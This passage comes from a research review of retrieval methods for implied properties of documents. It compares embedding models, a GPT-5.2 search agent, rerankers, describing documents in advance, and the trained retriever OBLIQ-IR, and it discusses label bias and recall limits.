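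The same method sharply lowered scores on writing style. Gemini scored 0.164 when it searched with the original passage, but rewriting the passage lowered the score to 0.018, and the agent scored 0.061. Tchuindjo and colleagues suggest that turning prose into a search query keeps its topic but loses its style. The prompts told GPT-5.2 to capture the author's style, but a description of short, dry sentences may not be written that way itself. The encoder then compares samples of prose with a description instead of with the original passage.

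The agent barely improved the search for chatbot failures. In such a failure, a chatbot may ignore an instruction given many turns earlier. In one example, a chatbot offers to create images and then says it can't. No single phrase identifies this contradiction, so it is hard to write a better search query for it.

*Seek* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which one model writes new queries and another grades the documents they retrieve against the original question. The grades guide the next search, so the judge can influence which documents enter the pool, unlike a reranker with a fixed list. The hearing results suggest that such a loop works poorly when none of the early results is close to the target, because the grades then contain little information about what to search for next.

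### Why a larger model can do worse

Qwen3 Embedding 4B has over six times as many parameters as the 0.6B version and produces longer vectors, yet it did worse on three of the five tasks. With the extended labels where they exist, it scored 0.059 to the smaller model's 0.073 on chatbot failures, 0.129 to 0.143 on mathematics and 0.033 to 0.046 on writing style. It scored several times higher than the smaller model on tweets and hearings, though both models scored below 0.05 on those tasks.

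Tchuindjo and colleagues tentatively suggest that these queries depend on subtle criteria that ordinary model improvements don't address. A larger model trained on mostly topical data could become better at ignoring everything except topic, including an author's habits. The writing-style scores fit this idea. BM25 scored 0.077, higher than either Qwen model, perhaps because authors keep using some favourite words when they change subject. With only 40 queries, the difference on chatbot failures may be due to chance.

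The Qwen model with longer vectors did worse than the other on three tasks. This counts against the view that vectors simply need more dimensions, but doesn't refute it, because the two models differ in other ways too. Keeping one vector per token, as late-interaction models do, helped only on some tasks. LateOn, a late-interaction model with only 149 million parameters, scored 0.083 on hearings, higher than every embedding model. Those queries retell a scene, and parts of the retelling can match parts of the transcript. On tweets, LateOn scored 0.010 and often returned tweets that stated the stance openly.

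Tchuindjo and colleagues suggest that Gemini's lead may come from its training data, but the model itself also differs from the others, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Labels from the same family of models

GPT-5 produced many of the labels, and the high scores that create the gap come from a closely related reading model, GPT-5.2. The two models may agree because they make the same mistakes. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that an evaluation is circular when the same procedure both ranks the documents and scores the ranking. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found evidence of favouritism when it used rerankers as judges, with each rating itself highest and others from the same family next. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) left open how far language models in general favour rankings by other language models.

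This objection is serious for tweets and chatbot failures. Whether a tweet implies a stance is often debatable, and a person might disagree with both models. For mathematics, the models' shared blind spots could be about which proofs count as using the same idea.

Tchuindjo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a different company, check some of the labels. In mathematics, Opus reviewed every group of problems together with their solutions and removed 41 of 273 members (15%). It checked much less of the tweet and conversation data. Both collections contain many duplicate texts, and the team gave all copies of a text the same label. Opus judged a text only if its copies had conflicting labels or if a label would spread to at least three documents, so most of these labels still depend on GPT-5. The team also checked samples by hand while building the benchmark but does not report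 how often people agreed with the final labels.

A better reply to the objection is that the gap is largest on the two tasks where relevance is a recorded fact. In the writing-style task, the queries are passages by human authors and the labels depend on who wrote each passage, so neither comes from a model. The reader still leads Gemini by 0.35, though it could have a different unfair advantage, since the passages come from public posts that GPT-5.2 may have seen in training along with their authors' names. In the hearings task, the answer is certain, but a language model wrote the recollections, and GPT-5.2 may interpret them more easily than a real person's.

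The score of 0.913 does not predict how well GPT-5.2 would do if it read the full collection. Apart from the known answers that the team added, the pool consists of documents that embedding models ranked highly, and the benchmark shows that these models are bad at detecting the property in question. They may have left out the wrong documents that would most confuse a reading model. The pool also contains far fewer wrong documents than the full collection. If GPT-5.2 ranked just one in 10,000 wrong passages above the right one, a pool of 300 would rarely contain such a passage, but the full set of hearings would contain about 21.

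The agent recognised nearly every hearing passage that its own searches found, which is some evidence that doesn't depend on added answers. Those passages may have been the easiest to recognise, because they were close enough to the query for Gemini to find them. Even so, the failure on hearings is too large for the added answers to explain. Gemini's top 100 contained the right passage for only 12.6% of queries, regardless of whether a reader would have recognised it.

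### Describing documents in advance

If a language model writes out each document's implied content in advance, as in *RL-Index*, it has to read the collection only once. At four characters per token, the chatbot conversations come to about 530 million tokens. At GPT-5.1's price of \$1.25 per million input tokens, cited earlier, reading them all would cost about \$660, plus the cost of writing the descriptions. That is far too much to spend on every query but may be acceptable as a one-time expense.

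*EnrichIndex* (2025) tested this on five collections of passages and tables. It beat strong baselines by an average of 11.7 points in Recall@10 and 10.6 points in NDCG@10, and its language model processed 293 times fewer tokens at search time. *RL-Index* uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the descriptions to make explicit the logical connections a future query might depend on.

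Tchuindjo and colleagues used the mathematics task to test the harder question of whether a model can describe the right thing without knowing what people will ask. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 100 to 200 words about each problem, covering its topic, structure and the techniques a solution would probably use. They added each description to its problem, including the problems used as queries, and searched with Qwen3 Embedding 4B. For comparison, they repeated the search with the fingerprints in place of the descriptions.

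The descriptions produced 23% to 35% of the fingerprints' improvement, depending on the measure. The fingerprints had a large advantage because GPT-5 wrote them with the solutions at hand and they later determined the labels. Opus saw only the problems and had to guess the techniques. The fingerprints also contain only the key idea, while a general description includes the topic, which can move the vector closer to those of problems that merely look similar.

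The same difficulty would affect the fable of the toad and the duck. A language model's description of it might mention envy, ingratitude, neighbours, drought and the risks of generosity, and a later search could be about any of them. In a single vector, each theme is only a small part of the whole. A system could store a separate vector for each theme, but it would still miss any that the model left out of its description.

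### Training for the tasks

Abdalla and colleagues put the hidden properties into the retriever itself. Their model, OBLIQ-IR, has three billion parameters and represents each text as a single vector of 3,072 numbers. To create training data, a language model first described the hidden property of a document and then wrote a query for it in one of three forms:

- For tweets, the query describes an implied stance in abstract terms.
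- For mathematics and writing style, it gives an example and asks for other texts with the same underlying method or style.
- For hearings, it imitates someone's hazy memory of an exchange.

The model was instructed to avoid names and rare words from the document. For each query, BM25 picked four hard negatives for their shared words. A retriever that relies on wording does badly on such training data, as in the hand-worked vitamin D example.

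Writing style needed an extra step, because a query that describes a passage tends to include its topic. The team used an existing encoder, trained on Reddit posts to place texts by the same author close together even when their subjects differ. They linked each of the 10,389 passages to its three nearest neighbours in that encoder's space and turned 5,000 of the 31,167 links into training pairs. In each pair, the query describes the style of one passage and the neighbour is the relevant document. Where both passages had known authors, 45.2% of the links joined texts by the same person, compared with 1.8% of random pairs.

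The table shows NDCG@10 with the original labels. All figures come from Abdalla and colleagues, who took the scores for Gemini and the agent from the benchmark.

| Task | Gemini Embedding 2 | GPT-5.2 agent | OBLIQ-IR without authorship links | OBLIQ-IR | OBLIQ-IR with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.068 | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.177 |
| Mathematics | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.171 |
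| Writing style | 0.164 | 0.061 | 0.096 | 0.211 | 0.080 |
| Hearings | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.281 |

Without reranking, OBLIQ-IR scored slightly higher than the agent on tweets and hearings, and it took 48 milliseconds per query, compared with the agent's 20 to 40 seconds. On mathematics, it was no better than Gemini until a reranker reordered its results, and even then it beat the agent by only 0.010. The reranker, a language model with 27 billion parameters, took 8.2 seconds per query.

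The gains on tweets and hearings are good evidence that training is at fault, because a single vector of ordinary length held far more of the relevant information once the training rewarded it. The exact cause of the gains is less certain, because the main results don't include the base model before this training. The team also didn't test whether queries in three matching forms work better than queries that are simply hard.

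The evidence is much clearer for the authorship links, which raised the writing-style score from 0.096 to 0.211. When the team replaced the linked neighbours with random passages, the score fell to 0.001, and 366 of the 512 queries returned the same first result. The benefit therefore came from the links, not from extra training on prose. But the Reddit encoder scored 0.206 by itself, so OBLIQ-IR mainly gained an ability that another model already had, although OBLIQ-IR found more of the right passages further down the list.

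The links did not help with hearings. Adding them lowered the score slightly before reranking, from 0.196 to 0.187. Abdalla and colleagues report a significant contribution of 0.085, but they compare the system with links and a reranker to one with neither, so the gain comes from the reranker.

Training on all 31,167 links instead of the generated writing-style queries raised the writing-style score to 0.374 but lowered the score on hearings to 0.055. The scores on mathematics and tweets hardly changed. Passages from hearings and essays are both long stretches of prose, and the model may have learned to compare their style at the expense of the events they describe. Similarly, in the earlier experiments, a dense retriever that learned negation got worse at ordinary search. The drop on hearings gives some support to the capacity view, though a better mix of training data might avoid it.

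OBLIQ-IR also benefited from knowledge of the test. The team matched the forms of its training queries to the benchmark's tasks and wrote them about documents from the collections the model later searched, though it did not use the benchmark's labels. A company could legitimately train on its own documents in this way, but the results are weak evidence of how well the model would handle a new collection or a new kind of hidden property, and Abdalla and colleagues do not claim that the gains would transfer.

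OBLIQ-IR scored 0.026 on chatbot failures, less than half of Gemini's 0.057. The researchers had no suitable training method for this task, and every kind of training data they tried made the model worse at it.

It is also unclear how the model identifies the task. The paper describes putting an instruction before each query, such as a request for problems with the same reasoning technique. But according to DataScience-UIBK's *OBLIQ-IR-3B-LoRA*, the research group's page for the released model, neither training nor evaluation used these instructions. If so, the model has to infer from the query alone whether style, method or stance matters. That is possible here because queries for different tasks look so different, but a user who enters a passage could want texts on the same topic, by the same author or with the same message.

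### What a later stage can repair

The case for a separate component assumes that the first search can be crude because a better model will rerank its results. On hearings, the reranker worked well when the first search had found the right passage. OBLIQ-IR's top 100 contained that passage for 79 of the 254 queries, and after reranking it was in the top ten for 75 of them. For the other 175 queries, the passage was not there to rerank, so even a perfect reranker could not have raised the score above 0.311. Rashid and Kellis's language models were limited in the same way when they improved lists of ten candidates.

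Longer lists contain more of the answers, as these recall figures for OBLIQ-IR show.

| Task | Answers in the top 100 | Answers in the top 1,000 | Top 1,000 as a share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 34.4% | 63.0% | 1.4% |
| Mathematics | 40.7% | 87.2% | 28.5% |
| Writing style | 43.5% | 75.2% | 9.6% |
| Hearings | 31.1% | 50.8% | 0.5% |

A reading model given 1,000 candidates would still miss almost half of the hearing passages. The high figure for mathematics is less impressive because 1,000 problems make up more than a quarter of that collection.

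A longer list also gives the reading model more chances to make mistakes. When Abdalla and colleagues extended the reranker's list from 100 candidates to 200, the score for mathematics fell by 0.010 and the score for tweets stayed about the same. They attribute this to the reranking method, which does less work on each candidate when the list is longer. A stronger reading model might do better but would cost more to run.

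On writing style, the reranker worsened a ranking that was already fairly good. Its general instruction to pick relevant passages lowered the score from 0.211 to 0.080, probably because the model judged relevance by topic. The score was 0.175 with an instruction to judge style and ignore topic, and 0.158 with a stricter one that listed the features of style to consider. GPT-5.2 scored 0.515 on the same task with a prompt about authorship, though from a pool that contained every answer. So a model that reads two texts together must also be able to recognise the property, and its prompt must specify which property to look for.

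For implied meaning, then, a separate component has to do more than check the documents a search returns. An agent can change which documents are returned, and a model can describe documents in advance to change what the search has to match. Both approaches helped on some tasks, but on hearings the agent still failed to find the passage for more than 80% of queries.
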